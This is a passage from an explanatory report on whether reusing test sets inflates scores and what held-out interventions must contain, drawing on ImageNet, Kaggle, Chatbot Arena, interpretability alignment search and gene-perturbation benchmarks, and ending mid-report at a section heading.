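A small change in the selection rule could move accuracy by 14 points, more than the drop to be explained, but this doesn't identify the cause of the drop. Agreement on the original images averaged 0.71, so by this measure the matched set was no harder than the original.

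Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that reuse might have inflated every model's score by roughly the same number of points. The ranking would then stay the same, and newer models would not lose more accuracy on new data than older ones. Ruling this out requires a random part of the original data that someone kept hidden from the start.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions offer a way to check whether reusing a test set leads to overfitting. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part, and contestants submit predictions for every case without knowing which part it belongs to. They see their public scores during the competition and their private scores only at the end. Since a random split makes the two parts equally difficult, public scores that are consistently higher than private ones are a sign of overfitting.

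Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), examined 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each and looked most closely at the 34 that Kaggle scored by accuracy. In 33 of these, private scores rose almost in step with public ones. The organisers of the other confirmed that its split was not properly random.

Overfitting should be worst among the submissions with the highest public scores, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top tenth separately. The table shows the four competitions scored on accuracy that had the most submissions.

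| Competition | Submissions | Public test cases | Private test cases | Public score of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 249,343 | Close to private |
| Insurance purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 | About 1 point too high |
| Speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 | About 1 point too low |
| Product images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 | Close to private |

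In the speech competition, reuse did far less harm than it could have in the worst case. With 24,263 submissions and 3,171 yes-or-no outcomes, the majority-vote trick could have produced a public score of about 99% from models that only guess. The real contestants' best public scores were, if anything, slightly too low.

Reuse may still have caused some overfitting. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. Improbably large gaps were more common than expected by chance, especially among the top submissions. However, in a competition with 200,000 test cases even a negligible gap is statistically significant, and the calculation assumes that similar submissions are independent. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that any overfitting was mild, and they question whether limiting reuse makes results more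 reliable.

The Kaggle results call for some caution because contestants know a private set will decide the winner, which gives them a reason to distrust their public scores that researchers publishing on an open benchmark don't have. The ImageNet study covers researchers without that incentive but can't fully separate the effect of reuse from that of difficulty, so the two studies together are stronger evidence than either one alone.

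Later assessments differ. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, accepts the finding but describes it as deeply surprising. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes public leaderboards as easy to overfit. But some of its examples are the competitions with the largest average gaps between public and private scores, so those examples can't show how common such gaps are.

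### Why similar models do less damage

Two models that are right and wrong on exactly the same test cases get the same score, so testing the second gives the researcher no new chance of a lucky result. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, argue that this helps explain why old test sets remained useful for so long. They define the similarity of two models as the share of test cases on which both are right or both are wrong.

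Across 66 ImageNet models, the average similarity was 85%. It would have been 62% if the models had the same accuracies but made independent errors. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%, so almost a third of the test set had no effect on how the models ranked.

Mania and colleagues then asked how many models researchers could score on 50,000 images and still be 95% confident that every score was within 1 percentage point of the model's true accuracy. An ordinary union bound allows 257,397 models of typical accuracy. Accounting for the models' similarity allows about four times as many. The number rises to about 100 million if we also assume that every model gets the easy images right and that errors on the rest are independent.

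These figures apply to models fixed in advance. With adaptive reuse, the bound has to cover far more models, because it must include every model that earlier scores could have led to. A score on 50,000 images can take 50,001 values, so after two scores there are up to 2.5 billion possible third models. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity can help in this case too, but only if the possible models resemble one another closely enough.

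An automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10, which used earlier results, produced highly similar models. Their average accuracy was 96.8%. Twenty of them, chosen at random, had an average similarity of 97.5%, while independent errors would have given about 94%. This makes it plausible that similarity prevented overfitting in adaptive searches, but doesn't prove it.

Other explanations may also be true. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers tend to build on models that beat the record and ignore the rest, which limits feedback much as their Ladder algorithm does. Recht and colleagues found little in their own data to favour one explanation over another.

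Models may be becoming more similar. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that more capable language models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds more similar mistakes among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Both papers treat this as a problem because a model is a poor judge of another model that makes the same mistakes, but the similarity could also allow a test set to be reused for longer before its results become unreliable.

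### Rankings last longer than scores

Moritz Hardt, who worked on the Ladder, the Kaggle study and the similarity study, has since turned this line of research into a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2026). In it, he argues that the main scientific product of a benchmark is its ranking of models, not their scores. In an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he is a director, he points out that statisticians advised locking test sets away, while machine learning researchers put them on the internet and made progress anyway.

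His most striking example is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers designed to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. They trained the main models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracies, however, don't carry over even between similar datasets.

Hardt doesn't assume that reuse does as little harm with language models. Outsiders don't know how much of a model's training text resembles the test, and a weaker model may rank higher because it trained on more text of that kind. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific examples before comparing them. This evens out their preparation for the task, but a model that has memorised the test answers could still have an advantage.

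Recent comparisons of old and fresh tests mostly concern this second problem. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that some models score sharply lower on coding problems released after their training data ends. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) generates private tests from articles and compares models' scores on them with their scores on public benchmarks. The private tests seem stable, since Llama3-8B's scores varied little when the researchers generated one test 32 times. But a model could score lower on a private test than on a public benchmark because the task is different.

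A low score on fresh questions may reflect a harder test or leaked training data of the kind *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* documents. Comparing old and fresh scores gives good reason to distrust the old ones, but it is weak evidence of how much harm repeated scoring does by itself.

### Publishing the best of many private tests

Chatbot Arena is a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. New prompts arrive every day, so developers have no fixed test set to overfit. But in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 that Google tested in the same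 period.

To test how much such a choice can raise a score, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference could easily be luck, but a company could have published the higher score. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

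The size of the advantage from many variants is less certain. The paper gives two figures for the gain in its simulation, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. Luck alone probably can't produce gains that large. A margin of error of 20 points implies a standard deviation of about 10, so the best of 27 identical copies would gain only about 20 points on average. A larger gain requires variants that really differ, and part of that gain reflects answers that users actually prefer.

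The identical copies also show that similarity between models doesn't protect a test when each model is tested on different items. The copies would have had the same score on ImageNet, where every model is tested on the same images, but in the Arena they faced different prompts, opponents and voters, so each could score higher by luck.

Singh and colleagues also measured how much training on Arena data helps. When they raised that data's share of a model's training examples from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks Arena rankings, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. Fresh prompts from the Arena would not expose this specialisation, because the model has learned what Arena users tend to ask and like.

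The paper discloses that several of its researchers work at Cohere, which competes in the Arena. The researchers recommend publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting how many variants a company can test at once. These remedies address selective reporting, which the ImageNet and Kaggle findings do not justify. Kaggle contestants also submitted many versions, but the winners then received a second score on a private test set.

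### Whether the argument carries over to interventions

The ImageNet, Kaggle and similarity studies all used ordinary test cases. None compared a reused set of interventions with a fresh one, so they provide no direct evidence that reuse is harmless for interventions. The argument therefore depends on how closely the conditions for testing interventions match those in the studies.

Intervention sets differ from the Kaggle competitions most in size. Five of the 34 Kaggle accuracy competitions had unusually large gaps between public and private scores. One was the competition with the faulty split. Of the others, one had a public set of 90 cases, two had private sets of 100 and 209, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues set these five aside as exceptions and suggest at least 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum. But intervention sets often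 contain only tens of interventions, so the exceptions are the better comparison.

The competition with seven people is especially relevant to biology because a gene-perturbation dataset may contain thousands of cells but only a few dozen switched-off genes. Cells with the same gene switched off aren't independent tests of whether a model can predict the effects of switching off new genes.

The gaps in these small competitions don't prove that contestants overfitted, since small sets also give noisy scores. In the two with small private sets, the gap shrank among the very best submissions, which is not what one would expect from overfitting. But other work points to small samples as the danger. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), a reanalysis of data on tuning, warns about overfitting to validation scores, particularly when data are scarce. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based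 competitions* (2016) reports that even the Ladder can overfit severely on a small sample. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of ARC Prize, an AI competition, had returned about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and they acknowledged a real risk of overfitting.

Similarity between models would not stop a small test set from inflating the best score. On 50 interventions, the best of 100 independent guessers, each with a 50% chance of being right, averages about 68%. The similarity of the ImageNet models implies a correlation of about 0.6 between one model's successes and another's. With that correlation, the best guesser's gain from luck is multiplied by √(1 − 0.6), or about 0.63, and its score still averages about 61%. With 10,000 test cases, the best score would average about 51% with or without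 the correlation.

Explanations of one network may also be less alike than image classifiers. Two explanations that differ only in using neighbouring layers will probably fail on many of the same interventions, but two that propose different variables may not. Researchers can check by scoring both on the same interventions and counting how often both pass or both fail. If each has an IIA of 0.75 and their failures are independent, they will agree on 62.5% of interventions. Agreement of 95% would mean that testing the second explanation adds little extra chance of a high score by luck. Similarity no longer gives this protection if each explanation is tested on its own random set of swaps, as happened with the identical models in the Arena.

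How much harm reuse does also depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Someone choosing between gene-perturbation models may need only a reliable ranking, which is what Hardt expects a benchmark to provide. But someone who claims that an explanation accounts for 90% of a network's behaviour needs an accurate score, because even the top-ranked explanation may be poor.

The evidence that reuse does little harm comes mostly from human researchers before 2020. AI agents can search much harder, although the agents in Bertran and colleagues' study overfitted little when given neutral instructions.

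Interpretability researchers could answer this question for their own field fairly easily by taking explanations already tuned on one set of swaps, drawing a fresh set from the same distribution, and comparing the scores. Because they control how the swaps are drawn, they would avoid the doubt about whether the new set is harder, which complicated the ImageNet study. Biologists would need to withhold a random share of their perturbations from the start, which is easiest for the organisers of a competition such as the Virtual Cell Challenge.

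## The case that what is held back matters more than how often it is used

A researcher who uses a held-out set only once may still learn very little if its interventions closely resemble those in the development set. On this view, a test's value depends mainly on how much the held-out interventions differ from the ones used for fitting. The clearest evidence comes from interpretability, where researchers obtained perfect held-out scores for explanations of networks that had learned nothing.

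### How distributed alignment search works

The simplest alignment map gives each variable in an explanation its own neurons, but this fails when the network spreads a variable over several.

In the earlier example of a network that totals bills, suppose a layer has two neurons. For a bill with goods costing G and a fee of F, the first neuron holds G + F and the second holds G − F. The network returns the first neuron's value as the total. A base bill with G = 6 and F = 1 gives the activations (7, 5), and a source bill with G = 20 and F = 2 gives (22, 18). If we swap in the source's cost of goods, the explanation predicts a total of 20 + 1 = 21. Copying the first neuron from the source gives 22, and copying the second leaves the total at 7.

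However, the sum of the two neurons is always 2G, and their difference is always 2F. We can replace the base's sum with the source's sum of 40, keep the base's difference of 2, and convert back to neurons. This gives activations of (21, 19) and a total of 21, as predicted.

Apart from scale, the switch to sums and differences is a rotation. Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically.

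1. Choose a layer, and decide how many of the rotated coordinates will stand for each variable.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation.
3. Draw a base and a source input, and use the explanation to work out what the output should be after the swap.
4. Run the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer. Rotate both sets of activations, copy the variable's coordinates from source to base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
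5. Adjust the rotation to make the predicted output more likely, without changing the network itself. Repeat from step 3 with other pairs.
6. Freeze the rotation and measure the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on held-out pairs.

A rotation can only find variables that the network stores linearly, and there is evidence that networks store some variables nonlinearly. The general definition of an alignment map allows any reversible function, so researchers can replace the rotation with a more flexible map, such as a small reversible neural network.

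### Any algorithm can fit any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom can make the test meaningless. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
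4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, some alignment map makes any algorithm for the task pass every interchange intervention.

In the proof, a swap can create a combination of coordinates that no ordinary input produces. The map has to turn this combination back into activations, and it can be built so that those activations lead to whatever output the algorithm predicts. There are always enough suitable activations, because the possible swaps can be listed one after another, while the activations leading to each output are too numerous to list. The network then appears to follow the algorithm, although the match comes from how the map was built.

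Sutter and colleagues call such a map a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem shows that the map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of swaps or that it would work on new inputs. We might therefore expect a held-out set to reveal the overfitting.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested this on four Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They used the task about Mary and John, in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. The explanation has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Changing that variable should switch the answer to the other name.

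They trained each map on a million swaps and tested it on sentences that were not in the training data. With flexible maps, the IIA was perfect for untrained, randomly initialised models of all four sizes, even though these models could not do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this result because it assumes that the network solves the task.

For the largest model, the most flexible map had near-perfect IIA throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Rotations reached near-perfect IIA only once the model was fully trained.

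These results arose because the training and test sentences used the same names. Opening the test set only once would not have prevented them, since a perfect score is too high to come from a lucky choice among a few maps.

Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the largest model with different names in the training and test sentences. For the untrained network, even flexible maps now had a low IIA on the test sentences. For the trained network, the flexible map still had a perfect IIA and the rotation did reasonably well. The new split distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that had not, which the original split did not. The private test set in the MIB benchmark also uses new names.

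A likely reason is that even a random network's activations contain information about the names and their order. A flexible map can learn to use that information to produce the right answer for each name used in fitting, but what it learns does not carry over to other names.

### How far the result goes

Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should be crucial in judging explanations, because it helps distinguish real understanding from memorised patterns. But their maps did generalise to ordinary test data. The theorem's kind of overfitting doesn't explain this, and they leave the reason open.

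Another of their experiments shows a map memorising its training swaps. They tested the explanation that a small network stores a copy of its first input. A flexible map trained on 1,000 swaps had an IIA above 99% on those same swaps, but with 1.28 million it could not exceed 55% on its own training swaps. The maps in the names task had learned something more general, since they worked on new sentences, but it was still tied to particular names.

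The test with new names covered one model size and one layer. A low IIA can also mean that the search failed to find a map that exists. When Sutter and colleagues tried five versions of the largest model, the search failed on one that had learned the task, and they suspect they had not tuned the search well enough.

Researchers could also have caught the problem without new names by running the same search on an untrained network as a control. If the untrained network scores just as high, the score is not evidence of what the trained network has learned. Restricting the map to rotations also helps, but Sutter and colleagues recommend this only when there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, they know of no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be.

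Using new names doesn't make a test set safe to reuse either, because choosing the best of hundreds of maps by their scores on those names would still be selection.

### When the test covers only one kind of case

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe an explanation that works for some pairs of inputs and fails for others. They trained GPT-2 Small to evaluate "(P and Q) or R", where P, Q and R are each true half the time. Distributed alignment search found activations that seemed to carry the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78.

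They then sorted the inputs into two groups so that swaps within each group almost always worked. "P and Q" was always false in one group and always true in the other. Swaps between the groups often failed.

We would expect this if the activations carried only R. When "P and Q" is false for both inputs, the answer is R, so swapping R swaps the answer. When it is true for both, the answer is true whatever R is. When it is true for only one, the predicted answer is right half the time. For two random inputs, "P and Q" has the same value in 10 cases out of 16 and different values in 6, so the expected IIA is 10/16 + 3/16, or 81%, close to the measured figure.

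The explanation would still score close to 100% on a held-out set of entirely new inputs if they all came from one of the groups. The set has to include swaps between the groups to reveal the error.

### Cells, genes, cell lines and studies

Biologists face the same choice when they split a dataset. Suppose an experiment measures 200 cells for each of 100 switched-off genes. If a researcher splits the cells at random, every gene appears in both the development and the test data. A table of the average response to each gene will do well on this test, although it can't predict the response to a gene it doesn't contain. Holding out whole genes removes this advantage. Holding out cell lines (populations of cells grown from a single source) or whole studies tests whether the model works in other cells or with another laboratory's data.

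In *VCBench*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test nine models, three of them simple baselines, on data from seven studies. They never split the data for a held-out gene, drug compound, cell line or donor between training and test sets. They also compare holding out items at random with holding out those that differ most from the training data, such as genes whose proteins have unfamiliar sequences. Both methods leave the same amount of data for training.

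The table shows how average scores changed when the held-out items were dissimilar instead of random. Overlap compares the 50 genes that a model predicts will respond most with the 50 that actually responded most. Correlation compares the predicted and observed changes across all genes.

| Held out | Data | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell lines | 170 cancer cell lines, three drugs | 21% lower | 3% lower |
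| Donors | Immune cells from eight people, one treatment | 10% lower | Little change |
| Single genes | One cell line | 23% lower | 7% lower |
| Compounds | 188 compounds, three cell lines | Lower | Lower |

A random split can therefore hold out whole cell lines or genes and still make a model look better than it would on ones less like those in the training data. The effect also depends on the score. For the dissimilar donors, every model had a correlation above 0.9 but an overlap of only about 0.35.

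Dissimilarity may not be the only cause. For single genes, the average squared error was about 10% lower on the dissimilar genes, which would normally suggest an easier test. If those genes have weaker effects, prediction errors would be smaller, but the 50 genes that respond most would also be harder to identify. Recht and colleagues faced a similar uncertainty with ImageNet.

The results for pairs of genes show more directly how much familiarity matters. None of the test pairs were in the training data, but sometimes one or both of the genes were, either alone or in another pair. Among the genes with the strongest responses, the models predicted the wrong direction of change about 36% of the time when neither gene in the pair was in the training data, 29% when one was, and 23% when both were. Even when both were, a model's overlap was below 0.20. A single benchmark score for "unseen pairs"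 would mix these three tests together.

Mao and colleagues trained six models on four datasets and used them to predict the results of a fifth, from a new study. All five datasets used the same cell line. The models predicted the right direction of change for only 57.4% of the affected genes. This rose to between 61.4% and 63.0% after the researchers used unperturbed cells to adjust for differences between the studies.

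Adding similar-looking data did not always help. One dataset from an earlier study improved all six scores on average, while another from the same study made all six worse.

The appropriate split depends on the claim. A laboratory that wants to fill gaps in its own experiment needs a test on new genes in the same cells, while a company that wants to use the model on other laboratories' data needs a test on a new study.

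### When an unseen intervention can be predicted

If a held-out intervention is too different from those in the development data, no model can predict its effects reliably, because the data do not contain the necessary information. *Intervention Generalization* (Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues, 2023) works out when the information is sufficient, using factor graphs that show which interventions can act jointly on a system.

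Suppose a biologist can switch off genes A, B and C, and writes 1 for off and 0 for on. A and B may interact in their effect on an outcome x, and so may B and C, but A and C do not interact directly. The probability of x is then proportional to a product of two unknown functions, or factors:

p(x; A, B, C) ∝ f₁(x; A, B) × f₂(x; B, C)

The biologist has tried every combination of A and B with C left on, and every combination of B and C with A left on. That makes six experiments, and none of them switches off A and C together. The result of switching off all three genes still follows from the others:

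p(x; 1, 1, 1) ∝ p(x; 1, 1, 0) × p(x; 0, 1, 1) / p(x; 0, 1, 0)

When we write each probability as a product of f₁ and f₂, the right side reduces to f₁(x; 1, 1) × f₂(x; 1, 1), the product we want. For example, suppose x is either high or low. The odds of "high" are 1 to 1 with only B off, 3 to 1 with A and B off, and 2 to 1 with B and C off. With A, B and C all off, the odds should be 3 × 2 / 1, or 6 to 1, a probability of 86%.

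This makes the triple a good intervention to hold out. If the true odds are clearly different and the other experiments were accurate, then the assumption that A and C do not interact directly must be wrong.

If A and C can also interact, the six experiments are no longer enough. The biologist can still predict the triple from all seven of the other experiments, as long as genes interact only in pairs. If the three genes can interact in a way that appears only when all of them are off, the other experiments cannot determine the result. A failed prediction may then show only that information was missing, and a correct one may be due more to luck or an extra assumption than to a better model.

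Experiments that switch off only one gene at a time show how each gene acts alone, but not how two genes interact. To predict from these data what happens when two genes are switched off together, a model needs an assumption about how their effects combine.

Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues compared such assumptions using simulators based on two biological datasets. They fitted models to single interventions and a baseline with no intervention, then tested them on combinations of interventions. Causal-graph models and factor models each did best when the simulator had the same structure as the model. A general-purpose method with no structural assumptions sometimes did surprisingly well, especially on the larger dataset, where its results nearly matched those of linear regression.

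Before running a test, researchers can ask whether the development data and the model's assumptions determine the held-out result. If they do, a failed prediction counts against the assumptions or the fit; otherwise, it may only show that more experiments are needed. Either way, someone who needs that prediction can't rely on the model.

### Holding back the relation between two variables

Researchers who have no interventions can instead hold back the joint observations of two variables. Schkoda, Faller and colleagues (2025) do this in *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out* to test algorithms that infer causal graphs from observational data. They choose two variables, X and Y, and run the algorithm once without Y and once without X. They then combine the two graphs to predict how X and Y are related, and compare the prediction with the real data.

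Suppose Z is the only other variable. The first run shows that X causes Z, and the second shows that Z causes Y. The only graph consistent with both is a chain from X through Z to Y. If the relations are linear, and the correlation is 0.8 between X and Z and 0.5 between Z and Y, the correlation between X and Y should be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Without an assumption about causes, that correlation could be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92. Schkoda and colleagues prove more generally that probability theory alone cannot recover the relation between X and Y from the two partial datasets.

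They compare each prediction with a baseline that uses no causal information and assumes X and Y are unrelated once the other variables are known. Here the baseline also predicts 0.4, so a correct prediction is no evidence for the direction of the arrows. The test is more useful with more variables, because the graph then shows which ones to take into account.

In simulations, the prediction error tended to rise with the number of mistakes in the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.66 for one algorithm and 0.23 for another. For the first algorithm, the method couldn't make a prediction in 23% of cases. Because the test uses only data collected without interventions, it can reveal a bad graph but can't directly show that a good one predicts the effects of interventions.

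### What a failed prediction refutes

Even with real interventions, a wrong prediction does not automatically refute a model, because someone has to decide which action in the world counts as which intervention in the model. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows that the most natural way of deciding this is circular.

One of their examples concerns cholesterol. Suppose a person's heart-disease score is twice their LDL cholesterol, minus their HDL cholesterol, plus noise. A researcher measures only total cholesterol. In ordinary data, the score is on average 0.5 higher for each extra unit of total cholesterol, so the researcher's model predicts that raising the total by 1 will raise the score by 0.5. A treatment then raises LDL by 1, which also raises the total by 1, but the score rises by 2.

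The researcher could reply that the treatment also changed how heart disease depends on total cholesterol, so it was not a pure intervention on the total. But if an action counts as an intervention only when it leaves the rest of the model intact, the researcher can dismiss any action whose outcome contradicts the model in this way. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under this definition, every causal model that fits the ordinary data passes every possible experiment.

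To avoid this, researchers need a rule for matching actions to interventions that does not depend on whether the model's prediction comes true. Jørgensen and colleagues consider one such rule, which allows only interventions that set a variable independently of its usual causes. Under that rule, the treatment counts as an intervention on total cholesterol and refutes the model.

A strict rule can also reject a model that is useful for some actions. A treatment that raised LDL and HDL by half a unit each would have raised the score by 0.5, as the model predicted. The model correctly predicts the effect of raising total cholesterol that way but not the other way, so whether it passes depends on which treatment the researcher holds back.

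Gene editing raises the same issue because an edit may affect genes other than its target, so the frozen plan should include the rule for excluding such experiments. In a neural network, the experimenter knows exactly which activations changed, but the alignment map determines which variable that change represents. If researchers choose a very flexible map because it makes the explanation's predictions come true, the test becomes circular again.

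### Why passing does not single out one mechanism

Two explanations can both pass the same test even when researchers know which one is right. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to evaluate "(P and Q) or (Q and R)". This formula always gives the same answer as "Q and (P or R)", but the two have different intermediate steps. The training also forced the network's second layer to store the intermediate steps of the first formula.

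With a rotation at that layer, the first formula had a perfect IIA and the second about 75%, so the test favoured the right one. With a flexible map, the difference almost disappeared, so the test could no longer rule out the wrong formula even though its swaps were new.

Opposite causal directions can also fit the same experiments. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two yes-or-no variables and four actions. A model in which the second variable causes the first explains every result if each action sets one variable. The reverse model produces exactly the same results if each action may change both. The reverse model works only when its parameters are finely tuned, which is a reason to doubt it, but the four experiments alone do not refute it.

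More held-out interventions can rule out more rival models, but any finite set leaves some. If a model correctly predicts the results of 50 interventions, so does any rival that makes the same predictions for those 50 and a different one for the next. Many such rivals are contrived and easy to dismiss. To test the serious ones, researchers can hold back interventions for which the rivals predict different results, such as forcing X to 2 in the report's opening example. That experiment can show that X causes Y, but not whether X acts directly or through a third variable.

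## How many interventions a test needs

Small held-out sets give noisy scores and are easier to overfit. It therefore makes sense to work out how many interventions a test needs before deciding how often researchers may use it.

### The precision of a pass-or-fail test

Suppose a researcher freezes a model and tests it on n independently drawn interventions, and it passes a share s of them. The standard error of s is √(s(1 − s)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of s. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends these formulas for tests of language models, and they also apply to held-out interventions. If the model passes half of them, the interval extends 14 percentage points on each side with 50 interventions, 10 with 100 and 3 with 1,000.

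The formula relies on an approximation that breaks down for small sets and extreme scores. If a model passes all 50 interventions, the half-width comes out as zero, although a model with a true pass rate of 94% would do the same about one time in 20. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this problem because it holds for any number of interventions and any true pass rate. Setting its bound to 5% and solving for n gives

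n = ln 40 / (2ε²)

Guaranteeing a half-width of 10 percentage points (ε = 0.1) therefore requires about 185 interventions, and guaranteeing 5 points requires about 740. The approximate formula gives roughly half these numbers.

Comparing two models is easier if both are tested on the same interventions. Suppose that, out of 100 interventions, both models pass 55, only model A passes 15, only model B passes 5, and both fail 25. A scores 70% and B scores 60%. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference has a half-width of 13 points, so A's 10-point lead could be due to chance. Miller recommends analysing the difference on each question instead. The models get the same result on 80 interventions, so the half-width falls to 8.5 points, which is less than A's lead.

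A test that separates easy interventions from hard ones needs enough of each. Suppose a researcher holds out 150 pairs of genes, and the development data contain neither gene for a third of the pairs, one gene for another third, and both for the rest. Each group has only 50 pairs, so the confidence interval for its result can have a half-width of up to 14 points.

### Many cells, one intervention

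A gene screen may measure a thousand cells for each gene it switches off, but those cells are not a thousand independent tests of a model. If the model is wrong about a gene, it will tend to be wrong about all the cells with that gene switched off, and measuring another thousand would mostly repeat the error. Treating such cells as independent is a mistake called pseudoreplication. *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies* documents similar correlations among cells from the same person and notes that single-cell studies rarely address them.

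The within-intervention correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between interventions. It is 0 if cells under the same intervention are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are identical. Suppose each cell's score has variance v and each intervention has m cells. The variance of the sum of those m scores consists of m variances of v and m(m − 1) covariances of ρv. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

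v(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

If the m cells from one intervention were independent, the variance of their mean would be v/m, where v is the variance of a single cell's measurement. A correlation of ρ between those cells multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the total number of cells by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cells.

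With 50 interventions, 1,000 cells for each and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.2, or about 201. The 50,000 cells therefore provide about as much information as 250 independent ones. Measuring only 100 cells per intervention would reduce this effective sample size to about 240, and adding more cells to the same 50 interventions could not raise it above 50/0.2 = 250. Spreading the 50,000 cells over 100 interventions would double it to about 500.

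Much smaller correlations matter too. *Single-cell differential expression analysis between conditions within nested settings* (Hafner, Sturm and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 cells per biological sample and a correlation of 0.05, where the variance is about 50 times what it would be for independent cells.

Miller found a similar effect in tests of real language models. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when ignoring this grouping and 1.34 when accounting for it. We would expect a test with a ninth as many independent questions to have an error three times as large.

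Interchange interventions can also overlap by sharing prompts. Fifty prompts give 2,500 pairings of a base with a source, but each prompt appears in 99 of them. If the network handles one prompt oddly, that may affect up to 99 results. A test on these pairings is much weaker than one on 2,500 pairs made from 5,000 different prompts.

### Resampling whole interventions

Researchers rarely know ρ in advance, and the number of cells differs from gene to gene. A cluster bootstrap avoids both problems by estimating the uncertainty from the results.

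1. From the 50 held-out interventions, draw 50 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each intervention drawn, keep all its cells and every model's predictions.
3. Recalculate the score, or the difference between two models.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% interval.

Drawing individual cells in the first step would make the interval in the earlier example about 14 times too narrow.

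Repeated splits need the same care. In *AmbiModBench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models on six splits of one gene screen, each with 218 test genes. This gave 1,308 results per model from only 792 different genes, so they resampled genes and kept each gene's results together. For the same reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

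Different interventions can also resemble each other. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, resampled single genes and then, as a check, whole families of related genes. Resampling families roughly doubled the width of the intervals, as if the test had only a quarter as many independent genes. They used nine families, which is few for a bootstrap, so the wider intervals are only approximate.

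Resampling families doesn't capture every connection. *CellChain* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about perturbations, warns that shared donors and control cells can link results from different clusters. For example, if an experimenter compares every gene with the same faulty batch of control cells, all the measured effects will be wrong in a similar way.

### The size of real tests

The table combines the gene screens that Panagopoulos and colleagues used with the private test sets that Arad and colleagues list for the interpretability benchmark MIB. Panagopoulos and colleagues tested on a fifth of each screen at a time. The half-widths assume a yes-or-no score, a pass rate of 50% and independent test items.

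| Dataset | Perturbations or private items | Size of one test | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkat, RPE1 and HepG2 cell lines (each) | 2,393 | 479 | 4.5 points |
| K562 cell line | 2,057 | 411 | 4.8 points |
| Virtual Cell Challenge | 150 | 30 | 18 points |
| Adamson screen | 86 | 17 | 24 points |
| MIB: school science, easy | 1,188 | 1,188 | 2.8 points |
| MIB: names, addition, subtraction (each) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
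| MIB: school science, hard | 586 | 586 | 4.0 points |
| MIB: colours | 50 | 50 | 14 points |

The number of cells is a poor guide to the size of a gene screen. The Virtual Cell Challenge data have more perturbed cells than the HepG2 screen (183,097 versus 140,497) but cover far fewer genes (150 versus 2,393). If ρ were 0.2 in both, the Challenge data would be equivalent to about 750 independent cells and the HepG2 data to about 11,000. Extra cells do make the measured response to perturbing each gene less noisy, which helps when effects are weak.

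### The cost of reserving interventions

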